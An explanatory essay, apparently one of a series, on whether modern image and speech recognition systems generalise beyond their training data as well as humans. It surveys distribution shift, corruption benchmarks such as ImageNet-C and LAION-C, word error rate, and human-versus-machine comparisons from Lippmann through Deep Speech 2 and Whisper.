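# Do modern vision and speech recognition systems generalise beyond their training data as well as humans?

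## What generalising beyond the training data means and how it is measured

Image recognition is the task of naming what a picture shows, and automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the task of turning speech into text. Nearly all current systems for either task are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions. Their numerical settings, called parameters, come from training on a finite collection of pictures or recordings (the training data) rather than from rules written by a programmer. The trained network is then used on pictures or recordings outside that collection. Some of these closely resemble the training data, while others differ from it, such as a picture of a street in thick fog, a caller with an accent the collection lacked, or a four-year-old's speech. Generalisation is the ability to get new inputs right, which is hardest when they are unfamiliar. People appear to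 generalise well. Whether machines now do so equally well is disputed, partly over the facts and partly over what a fair test would be.

### Training and testing

Each training example pairs an input, written X, with the right answer for it, called the label and written Y. In ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of this research, X is a photograph and Y is one of 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the collection has more than a million images. For Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, X is up to thirty seconds of audio and Y is the transcript. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts, all from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022).

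The network makes a prediction for an example, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction is, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Repeating these steps many millions of times lowers the average loss on the training examples. Developers want a low average loss on every input the system will ever receive, but nobody can collect all of those inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the free online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, therefore treats the average loss on the training examples as a practical substitute.

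To find out how good the substitute is, developers hold some examples back. The usual method is to shuffle the collection, train on one part and test on the rest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out the logic. Suppose there is an underlying source D from which labelled examples come. The number of interest is the chance that the model f errs on a fresh example from that source:

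L_D(f) = P[ f(x) ≠ y ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody can compute this directly, so developers compute L_S(f), the model's error rate on a test set S also drawn from D. If nobody has used S to tune the model, the two should differ only by sampling error. With 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way.

That guarantee is strong, but it covers only D. A system's training distribution is the range and relative frequency of the inputs it learned from, and a shuffled test set has the same distribution by construction. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the training distribution in some respect that matters for the task. A shuffled test set contains almost no OOD inputs.

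*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy problem to show what can go wrong. A small network is trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules give the right answer, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A test set drawn at random from the same kind of pictures keeps these coincidences, so all three rules pass and the score doesn't show which one the network uses. When the shapes appear at random positions, the position rule does no better than guessing. The network had learned the position rule.

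They call such a rule a shortcut, and shortcuts also occur outside toy examples. Cows mostly stand on grass in photographs, so a classifier can score well on "cow" by detecting grass but fail on a cow on a beach. A system for spotting pneumonia in chest X-rays had in part learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, for instance from a metal token in the image. Because hospitals differ in how many pneumonia patients they see, this works well on new scans from the same hospitals.

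One could object that a system with a good test score has at least earned some benefit of the doubt, and that a lower score elsewhere might have dull causes. Recht and colleagues deal with this by splitting the difference between the error on an old test set S and on a new one S′, from a new source D′, into parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

L_S − L_D is the adaptivity gap. Researchers who try hundreds of models on the same test set and keep the best ones will slightly overestimate how well those models perform. L_D′ − L_S′ comes from random variation in which examples were drawn for the new test set. L_D − L_D′ is the distribution gap, the effect of changing the source of the data. When a score drops on new data, it takes some work to show that the distribution gap is the cause.

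### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it meets later. Probability notation makes it possible to say which difference. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X),

where P(X) is how often each kind of input turns up and P(Y | X) is how likely each label is, given the input. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays put. ("Covariate" is the statisticians' word for an input variable.) Dive into Deep Learning gives the case of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The pictures are very different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat.

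Two other changes are easy to confuse with this. In a label shift, the mix of answers, P(Y), changes, while each category looks the same as before. This happens when a developer trains a system on equal numbers of pictures from 1,000 categories and then releases it into a world with far more dogs than bassoons. In a concept shift, the meaning of the labels changes, so P(Y | X) changes. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. The correct word for the same can of cola depends on the state, so getting better at recognising cans would not solve the problem.

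The dispute over whether machines generalise as well as people is almost entirely about covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answers do not. Fog changes how a bus looks but not what it is, and an accent changes how a word sounds but not which word the speaker meant. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a test built from deliberately strange image distortions, defines its task in these terms.

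Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. If the relation between inputs and labels could change arbitrarily, the correct label for the same picture could change from "cat" to "dog" overnight, and neither people nor machines could learn from past examples. Even if P(Y | X) stays fixed, statistics only partly solves the problem. The textbook remedy is to weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is the density of that input in training and p* is its density in use. If foggy pictures are ten times as common in use as in training, each foggy training picture counts ten times. If the training set has no foggy pictures, the denominator is zero and there are no foggy examples to reweight. People who ask about generalising *beyond* the training data usually mean this situation.

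The definition also becomes unclear when an input never occurs in training, because there is no training-time P(Y | X) at that point to compare with the later one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses this by matching each input from the old source with a counterpart from the new one and comparing the labels within each pair. The matching uses optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible. This keeps the quantity well defined even when the two sources do not cover the same inputs. Most recognition experiments take a cruder approach, altering a picture or recording with a known label and keeping the label.

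A photograph in a shifted test keeps its original label, such as "dog", even if it has been blurred so much that no observer could recognise the animal. A bad score can therefore mean that the system generalises poorly or that nobody could pass the test. Only a human baseline, the score people get on the same test under stated conditions, can distinguish between the two.

### Corruptions and natural shifts

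Researchers produce shifted test data in two main ways, and the results do not always point in the same direction.

A corruption is an artificial alteration of an image or recording, such as noise or blur, applied at graded strengths. The standard image example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by running ImageNet photographs through 15 kinds of alteration at five severities each. For fog, a program draws an artificial fog bank over the picture, a different one for each photograph. They define corruption robustness as the average accuracy over the corruptions C one expects to meet,

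E over c in C of P[ f(c(x)) = y ],

so it is an average case. It is a different thing from resistance to adversarial examples, where an attacker searches for the one tiny change that fools a particular network. In speech the equivalent is noise mixed into a clean recording. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, do this at signal-to-noise ratios from 40 decibels, where the noise is faint, down to 10.

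A natural shift comes from newly collected real data, such as new photographs or recordings of new speakers. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, count a shift as natural only if the images are unaltered. One of their examples is ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in a variety of scenes, which shares 113 categories with ImageNet. For speech, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, include recordings of children, who have higher voices, irregular rhythm and frequent false starts. Most of the usual training recordings are of working-age adults.

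With artificial corruptions, the experimenter knows exactly what changed and by how much, and can increase the change until the system fails. However, results on computer-generated fog, for example, may not carry over to real fog. Natural data avoid this problem but can mix several causes of error. Shah and colleagues give the example of Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, where a single clip may combine a cheap microphone, a noisy room and a non-native speaker. If a system does badly on it, the score doesn't show which of these was responsible. The two methods also overlap, since the noise that Shah and colleagues add includes recordings of real environments, and Tay and colleagues pass genuine conversations through simulated phone lines.

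### The scores

The basic measure for images is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the system's highest-ranked label is correct. The main measure in the ImageNet competition was long the more lenient top-5 accuracy, which gives credit if the correct label is among five guesses, because a photograph may show a desk, a lamp and a cup but have only one label in the answer key. Scores also depend on the number of categories. Blind guessing is correct 0.1% of the time with 1,000 equally common categories and about 6% of the time with 16. Li and colleagues used 16 because they could not test enough people on hundreds of categories.

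For speech the standard measure is word error rate (WER). A program lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript and finds the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. The edits are substitutions (S, a wrong word), deletions (D, a missing word) and insertions (I, an extra word). With C for the words the system got right,

WER = (S + D + I) / (S + D + C),

and the denominator is simply the number of words in the reference. Suppose someone tells a phone "delete the last message" and the system writes "delete all the last messages". The word "all" is an insertion and "messages" for "message" is a substitution. That makes two errors over four spoken words, a WER of 50%.

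A WER can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words as errors but divides the total by the number of words the speaker said. If the speaker says "stop" and the transcript reads "stop the music now", there are three insertions for one spoken word, so the WER is 300%. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) note in *Too Good to Be True* that WER passes 100% whenever insertions outnumber correct words. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, which is better than the score for the transcript that got "stop" right but added three words. Because a recogniser caught in a loop can repeat a phrase many times, de Oliveira and colleagues cap each recording's WER at 100% before averaging.

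Every error also counts the same. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the example of the name "Patrick", where a system gets the same penalty whether it writes "Patricia" or "playing". In the phone example, "all" could cause a mailbox to be deleted and the stray plural is harmless, but each adds 25 points.

WER can also count errors when a system has heard the words correctly. If the reference transcript splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", a system that writes it as one word is marked as making a substitution and a deletion. Radford and colleagues therefore standardise spelling and formatting before scoring, and warn that a standardiser developed by looking at one system's output may favour that system. WER also depends on which reference is used. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) scores dictation against both the script that people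 read from and what they actually said, and repeats and self-corrections count as insertions only against the script. Two WER figures for the same recording can therefore differ a good deal with no difference in hearing, which can distort comparisons between a machine's figure and a human one from another paper.

A score on shifted data still mixes two things, how good the system is in general and how well it stands up to the shift. Shah and colleagues subtract the WER on clean speech from the WER on the altered speech and report the difference. Taori and colleagues argue that for images a plain subtraction is not enough. Take one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, and it also lost far more. They fit a curve β to ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on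 the standard one, and define effective robustness as whatever a model achieves above that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f)).

A model with ρ = 0 does as well as its standard score would lead one to expect, and no better.

### Why it matters for safety

The question matters in AI safety largely because systems can be confident when they are wrong, which accuracy figures do not capture. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential list of practical research problems, has a chapter on robustness to distributional change. Its leading example is a speech system trained on clean speech, which does very badly on noisy speech yet is often "highly confident in its erroneous classifications". Some of the authors had seen this happen in recognisers they trained themselves. One of them, Dario Amodei, made the same point about accents in an interview with the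 Future of Life Institute (2016).

The chapter sets two requirements for a system that moves from a training distribution p₀ to another distribution p*. It should often perform well on p*, and it should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request human help. Failing the second requirement is arguably worse. A doctor's office can tolerate a diagnostic program that flags scans it cannot read much more easily than one that gives wrong diagnoses with high confidence, because nobody rechecks those. Similarly, if a vehicle moves only when its vision system reports a clear route, and the system wrongly reports one in an unfamiliar scene, the safety check fails without warning. Engineers also cannot assume they are in the benign case of a pure covariate shift. The chapter calls that assumption untestable, because checking it would require labels that are unavailable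 when the system is in use.

Ten years later, more depends on the transcript, because voice agents carry out the spoken instructions they receive. Tay and colleagues worry, among other things, that a recogniser will complete a cut-off sentence with plausible words nobody spoke. If an agent has access to someone's files, turning "delete" into "delete all" could erase files the user wanted to keep. WER is of little use here because it counts one error whether a listener leaves a blank for a word she missed or a machine fills in a wrong one.

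### Three answers

Some researchers hold that machines have caught up with humans. For images, Li and colleagues report that the best models match or outperform the best human observers on distortions they designed to be unfamiliar. For speech, Radford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Whisper approached human accuracy and robustness, and de Oliveira and colleagues now report that recent recognisers outperform human listeners on noisy recordings.

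People still generalise better than these systems. *GestaltBench* (2026) supports this by comparing people with current vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, on pictures that make sense only when the viewer joins local cues into a whole. For speech, Tay and colleagues and *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) argue that excellent scores on clean recordings do not carry over to noise and unfamiliar speakers. This is less direct evidence that people are better, because it rests mainly on increases in the machines' own error rates.

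Li and colleagues are among those who think the usual tests no longer measure generalisation. Web-scale training sets contain hundreds of millions of images or more, or hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, gathered mostly from the internet. These data already include blur, noise and compression, so Li and colleagues regard most of ImageNet-C as no longer out-of-distribution (OOD) for models trained on them. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) looks for concepts that vision-language models still fail to recognise.

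The other answers compete with each other, but someone can accept the last one and still believe that machines have caught up, provided the evidence comes from better tests. Li and colleagues take roughly this position.

Much of the disagreement is about the human baseline. Radford and colleagues observe that a person usually sits a test with no practice on that kind of data, while the machine has often trained on thousands of examples from the test's own source, so the two scores measure different abilities. This was the case when researchers first announced human-level scores on ImageNet and on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) think that even equal scores may not mean much if humans and machines make different mistakes. They also note that a person has no finite, recorded training distribution, only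 a lifetime of seeing and hearing, so it is unclear what would count as OOD for a human. Most people use this technology through commercial services, whose providers rarely disclose in detail what the systems were trained on. Outsiders can therefore measure how these systems behave on an unusual input, but cannot establish how much it differed from the training data.

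## The case that machines have caught up in image recognition

The case rests mainly on laboratory comparisons carried out in Tübingen, Germany, and published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers distort photographs, show them to people in a darkened room, and test image-recognition models on the same kind of pictures. Both people and models sort the pictures into 16 everyday categories. The distortions include corruptions such as noise or blur, and changes of style, such as reducing a photograph to a silhouette. People easily outperformed the models in 2018, but by 2025 the best models matched or beat them. Robert Geirhos is an author of all three main papers, so the reversal doesn't come from a rival group using an easier test.

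### People far ahead in 2018

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compares people and networks on 16 broad categories, such as dog, car, chair and bottle, made by grouping part of ImageNet. The grouping was needed because ImageNet's 1,000 categories include over a hundred breeds of dog, while people who see a German shepherd mostly call it a dog. Participants answer by clicking on one of 16 icons. For a network, a program adds up the probabilities of all the breeds to get a total for "dog", does the same for the other categories, and takes the category with the highest total as the answer.

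People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds before a noise pattern replaced it. Signals in the brain travel both forwards and backwards between visual areas, but the networks in the study process an image in one forward pass. The brief exposure and the noise pattern were meant to limit people to something similar. The study therefore measured how well people recognise images at a glance.

The researchers tested three networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, on twelve distortions, and collected 82,880 human judgments. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and false-colour pictures. People were slightly ahead on low contrast and on two manipulations of the image's spatial frequencies. They were well ahead on the other seven, which were random pixel noise, blur, a filter that keeps only fine detail, rotation, and three settings of a program that scrambles the picture locally.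 The networks' answers also became concentrated in a few categories as the pictures got worse. ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy picture a bottle, while people continued to use all 16 categories about equally.

To test whether the networks only lacked practice, the researchers trained new ones directly on distorted pictures. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on, but the skill hardly carried over to others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to a person, yet a network trained on one did little better than guessing on the other. Even networks trained on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise scored only 11% to 14% on the missing one. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network that has trained on the missing noise scores above 70%.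 People scored 46% on the uniform noise.

The researchers give the example of a carnival parade, where someone who has never been in a shower of confetti can still recognise objects through it. They thought a network could not be trained on every possible distortion, because the number of distortions is unlimited.

### What had changed by 2021

Three years later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger comparison, with 52 models, 90 participants and 85,120 human judgments on 17 sets of pictures. Twelve sets reused the distortions from 2018, with new human data. The other five contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and "cue conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. According to the paper's appendix,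 participants first practised the task on 320 undistorted pictures, but not on distorted ones, and could earn a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy.

Two of the 52 models beat people on average across the 17 sets. The test's online leaderboard, *modelvshuman*, lists Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, at 82.9%, and a large vision transformer trained on 14 million at 73.3%. The next model, CLIP, scored 70.8% and fell just short of people, so the human average was between 71% and 73%. In 2021, then, the best network was about 10 points ahead of people, while ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, scored 55.9% and was about 15 points behind.

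Because the 52 models differed in training data, architecture and training objective, Geirhos and colleagues could examine which of these had closed the gap. More training data had the largest effect. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images were more accurate than similar networks trained on ImageNet's roughly one million. But more images did not always produce higher accuracy. The best model trained on 940 million images scored 69.8% on the leaderboard, less than the transformer trained on 14 million.

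Architecture helped too. Most earlier image networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and calculates how each patch relates to all the others. Transformers trained on about a million images already did better than standard convolutional networks, and training on 14 million improved them further.

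Changing the training objective mostly did not help. Self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, generalised about as badly as ordinary ones. One family of them, SimCLR, did better on some distortions because of the altered pictures used in its training, and ordinary networks trained with the same alterations did just as well. Training against adversarial examples made networks worse. The more of this training a network had received, the more ordinary distortions reduced its accuracy, and rotating the picture by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with their accompanying text, came close to people on accuracy. But a ResNet-50 trained with the same objective did badly, so the benefit seems to come from combining the objective with a transformer.

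The average combines twelve sets on which models were ahead with five on which people were ahead: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue conflict pictures and blur. All five remove or contradict fine surface texture and leave mostly the overall shape. Someone interested mainly in line drawings could correctly conclude from the same data that people were still better.

The models in the 2021 paper beat people who again saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and the researchers say that people might do better with more time. The researchers also thought that CLIP had probably been trained on plenty of greyscale and low-contrast pictures from the web, which would make those sets less of a test of generalisation.

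### A model with 22 billion parameters

In 2023 Google researchers tested a much larger vision transformer, ViT-22B, on the same 17 sets. The model, described in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), was trained on about four billion images and then fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, more specific set of data) on ImageNet. Its best version scored 83.7%, more than 10 points above the human average from 2021. It beat Noisy Student, which had trained on less than a tenth as many images, by only 0.8 points.

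The result also depends on the size of the pictures used for fine-tuning, which has little to do with how much the model has learned. The researchers fine-tuned three versions, on pictures 224, 384 and 560 pixels wide. The first scored 83.7% and the second 79.8%. The third is not among the ten most accurate models on the *modelvshuman* leaderboard, so it cannot have scored above 68.2%, which is below the human score. In *Scaling vision transformers to 22 billion parameters*, Padlewski and Djolonga (2023), who announced the model for Google, acknowledge that the three versions do not perform equally well and that "many important differences" between human and model perception remain.

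The order was different on the natural shifts of ObjectNet, where the 560-pixel version scored slightly higher than the 384-pixel one, at 75.7% against 74.6%. The same paper offers some of the clearest evidence that large models generalise better than their standard scores suggest. When ViT-22B and its four-billion-parameter predecessor, ViT-e, were fine-tuned at the same resolution, with parameters averaged during training, they scored almost the same on ImageNet, at 90.6% and 90.7%. On ObjectNet, ViT-22B scored 76.7% and ViT-e 72.5%, a gain in effective robustness because the ImageNet scores did not predict it. However, the paper gives no human score for ObjectNet, so this is evidence that machines are improving, but not that they have caught up.

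### LAION-C, a test designed to be unfamiliar

One objection to all these results is that web-trained models have already seen similar pictures. Li and colleagues built LAION-C to address it. They used 4,368 ImageNet photographs, 273 for each of 16 categories, after removing by hand any that could belong to two. They applied six distortions to each photograph, at five strengths each, which made 131,040 pictures. The categories differ somewhat from those of 2018 and include butterfly, snake and musical instrument.

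Mosaic replaces each small tile of a photograph with a piece of another photograph that has a similar average colour. Glitched slides blocks of the picture sideways and pulls its colour channels apart, like a damaged video file. Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short strokes, each in the average colour of the area it replaces. Geometric Shapes scatters between 150 and 1,000 squares, circles, stars and similar figures over the picture, and Stickers does the same with between 100 and 1,200 small patches from other photographs. The shapes and stickers hide more than 60% of the object at the lowest strength and more than 90% at the highest. Luminance Checkerboard lays a 14-by-14 grid over the picture and alternately brightens and darkens the cells.

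Li and colleagues offer evidence that the pictures in LAION-C are new to web-trained models. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images, for the corruptions used in the older ImageNet-C test, and easily found similar pictures. This shows that the old test is familiar to such models, but not that the new one is unfamiliar. They also found that strong models all score near the top on ImageNet-C but differ widely on LAION-C, where scores are much lower. Difficulty is a weak sign of novelty, however, since a picture can be hard because little of the object is left, and people found LAION-C hard too.

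The third and better piece of evidence uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This measures how far apart two collections of pictures are in the average and spread of their features, which are numbers a neural network produces to summarise each picture's content. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. Because FID compares whole collections, it cannot rule out that some pictures similar to LAION-C's exist on the web. Also, the two models that scored highest learned from collections other than LAION, of about 30 and 38 million images. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that LAION-C is considerably less familiar to web-trained models than earlier tests were.

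Nineteen students made 11,400 judgments. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, compared with 200 milliseconds in the earlier studies, plus two seconds to answer, so their scores cannot be attributed to a brief glimpse. The warm-up used clean pictures and distortions that did not appear in the real test, so the students had no practice with the six distortions they were tested on.

The machines were 58 vision models and two general-purpose assistants that accept images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each assistant classified a sample of 48,000 pictures. The table gives the accuracy reported by Li and colleagues, in percent, averaged over the five distortion strengths. "Best person" is the participant who scored highest on that distortion. EVA-G and EVA-02 had the highest overall scores of the vision models.

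| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
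| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 |

On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, the best people and the best models have similar scores, though people beat every model at the highest strength of Vertical Lines. On the other three distortions, the best models are far ahead. On Luminance Checkerboard, the top model, a large vision transformer adapted from a CLIP model, scored 98.6%, 35 percentage points above the best person.

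People and machines both score low on these pictures, so some of them might not be recognisable at all. Li and colleagues checked by fine-tuning one large transformer on more than 336,000 other ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic. At the highest strength of Vertical Lines, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The information needed to recognise most of these pictures is therefore still there, although the fine-tuned model probably extracts it in ways that people do not. Machines may have caught up with people here, but on Vertical Lines neither reaches 60% without such training, even though over 90% is possible.

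### How well the comparison holds up

The LAION-C study's headline finding, that the best models match or beat the best people, rests on comparing the highest score among many models with the highest among a few people in each condition. Each of the 19 participants saw only two of the six distortions, so the top human score in each condition is the best of about six. Each person also judged only about 60 pictures at each strength of a distortion, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way for someone with a true accuracy of 50%. The highest human score is therefore partly due to luck, which makes people look better than they are. Choosing a different winning model for each condition also overstates what machines can do, since nobody can run a system that always switches to the best model.

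A fairer test is to compare a single model with the average person. EVA-02 scores higher on all six distortions, by 3 points on Mosaic, 7 on Glitched, 12 on Stickers, 15 on Vertical Lines, and more than 40 on each of the other two. EVA-G does slightly worse than the average person on Mosaic and Glitched, so the small margins depend on the choice of model, though the large ones do not. Only strong models beat the average person. A standard ResNet-50 scored 19.9% overall, against the average person's 47.0%.

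A more serious worry is that the models may be relying on the background. At the higher strengths, stickers cover nearly the whole object, and some models still name it correctly. Li and colleagues think these models identify the object from the strips of background left between the stickers, and grant that models "in all likelihood" use background pixels on some of the distortions. That would be the same sort of shortcut as recognising a cow by the grass. A model loses no points for this on LAION-C, because the distortions change how a photograph looks but leave the objects in their usual surroundings, so it could do very well on the benchmark and still fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

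The researchers reply that the best models do well across very different distortions, so they can't be relying on any single cue that one distortion would destroy. This is plausible for Luminance Checkerboard, which leaves the whole object in view. It is hard to see why background clues would give a model a 30-point advantage there over people who could see the same background. The worry about background clues remains for the two distortions that cover the object.

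Training may explain part of the lead on covered objects. The EVA models were trained to predict hidden parts of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this made them robust to occlusion. If so, hidden objects were less new to these models than the feature distances suggest. But the evidence is mixed. BEiT-v2, also trained to fill in hidden parts, got 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes. The transformer that started as a CLIP model, with no such training listed, scored 55.4% on Geometric Shapes, well above the best person.

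The overall scores also depend on which six distortions are averaged and could be quite different with another six, so the results for individual distortions are more informative. Li and colleagues included some distortions that are difficult for human vision because earlier tests had kept to things people do well. That is a sensible design, but about 70% of EVA-02's lead over the average person comes from two of the six, Luminance Checkerboard and Geometric Shapes. The set leaves out the sketches and silhouettes on which people led in 2021.

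GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro support the case less well than the specialised models do. Both beat the average person overall, but only because of their results on the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. Both trailed the average person on Mosaic and Glitched, with Gemini 25 points behind on Glitched. OpenAI and Google have since replaced these 2024 versions, so the losses are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

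## The case that machines have caught up in speech recognition

Speech recognisers began much further behind people than image models did. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compiled the published comparisons on six collections of recordings, from single spoken digits to telephone conversations. People did better on all six, often making less than a tenth as many errors. In several direct comparisons since 2022, the best recognisers have matched or outperformed human listeners. Most of these comparisons used short sentences, and the strongest results are in English.

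### From far behind to level on some read speech

The best recogniser Lippmann could find got 0.72% of spoken digit strings wrong. Listeners got 0.009% wrong, each making two or three mistakes in more than 25,000 recordings. On Switchboard telephone conversations, a recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 43%, compared with about 4% for human transcribers.

Unfamiliar conditions raised the machines' error rates far more than people's. In one study, researchers added the noise of a moving car to sentences from the Wall Street Journal. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, where the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise, listeners had an error rate of only about 1%. The recogniser's word error rate was above 40%, and it was still 12.8% after an algorithm adjusted the recogniser to that noise. In another study, switching from a good microphone to a cheap one raised a recogniser's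 word error rate from 6.6% to roughly 24%, while the rate for a panel of listeners rose from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

Lippmann had evidence that people were better than machines at hearing the sounds themselves, not just at guessing what a speaker was likely to say. Listeners heard nonsense sentences made of words picked at random from a list of 1,000, so that no word helped them predict the next, and they got only 2% of the words wrong. A recogniser with a vocabulary of the same size, and no information about which words tend to follow which, got 17% wrong.

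Lippmann's comparison used favourable scores for both machines and people. He took the best machine score on each collection, although no single recogniser did that well on all of them. Some of the human scores were improved by correcting spelling or taking a majority vote among listeners, either of which could halve the error rate. A tenfold gap remains after allowing for both adjustments.

By 2015 the gap had closed on some tests. *Deep Speech 2* describes a recogniser that the Chinese company Baidu trained on about 12,000 hours of transcribed English speech. For a human baseline, the researchers paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to transcribe the same test clips, most of them about five seconds long. Each clip went to two workers, who could replay it as often as they liked, and the researchers kept the better transcript. The table gives WER in percent.

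| Test recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper sentences, 1992 test | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| Newspaper sentences, 1993 test | 4.98 | 8.08 |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, clean set | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, harder set | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| British, Irish, Australian and similar accents | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| Accents of continental Europe | 17.55 | 12.76 |
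| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Sentences read in quiet | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| Sentences read on a bus, in a café or outdoors | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| Quiet sentences with such noise added later | 45.05 | 31.33 |

Baidu's system matched or beat human transcribers on most of the clean read speech but did worse than them on nearly everything else. On sentences recorded in real noise, it made almost twice as many errors as they did. Progress was still fast, since Baidu's previous system had a word error rate of 68% on those noisy sentences.

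Deep Speech 2's wins on read speech are less impressive than they look, because the workers it beat were not very accurate. In one of the studies Lippmann reviewed, native listeners had an error rate of 2.6% on Wall Street Journal sentences in quiet. Baidu's workers had error rates of 5% to 8% on sentences from the same newspaper, and Deep Speech 2 would have lost to the earlier listeners. The comparison is rough because the sentences and scoring differed, but it suggests that in 2015 machines had caught up with casual transcribers and not yet with careful ones. The system's losses on noisy speech and most accents are more convincing, because even casual transcribers did better.

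### What Whisper changed

Within seven years of the Baidu paper, the best WER on the clean LibriSpeech set fell from 5.3% to 1.4%, far below the workers' 5.8%. The Baidu researchers had suspected that there was little room left for improvement on clean read speech. But Radford and colleagues found that recognisers trained on LibriSpeech, which is made up of audiobook recordings, made roughly twice as many errors as a person on other recordings, even when they had matched or beaten that person on LibriSpeech.

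OpenAI tried to avoid this with Whisper by training it on 680,000 hours of wide-ranging audio from the web. The approach is called weak supervision because nobody had checked the transcripts that came with the audio. Many were the output of older speech recognisers, so Radford and colleagues wrote filters to remove them. The filters looked for signs that a human probably hadn't written the transcript, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. Other filters removed audio whose language did not match its transcript. After training a first model, the researchers inspected the sources on which it did worst and removed those with partial or misaligned transcripts.

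Most of the test collections come with training data, but they did not fine-tune Whisper on it before testing. This put Whisper in roughly the same position as a person who takes the test without preparation, unlike the systems that researchers had earlier declared human-level on Switchboard.

The clearest result comes from comparing Whisper with a version of Meta's wav2vec 2.0 trained on LibriSpeech. The two models have the same WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings, so any difference on other recordings is a difference in effective robustness. The figures are again WER in percent.

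| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, clean set | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| TED talks | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Common Voice, sentences read by volunteers | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| Interviews in regional African American English | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| Meetings recorded with one distant microphone | 67.6 | 36.4 |
| Average of all 13 sets other than the clean one | 29.3 | 12.8 |

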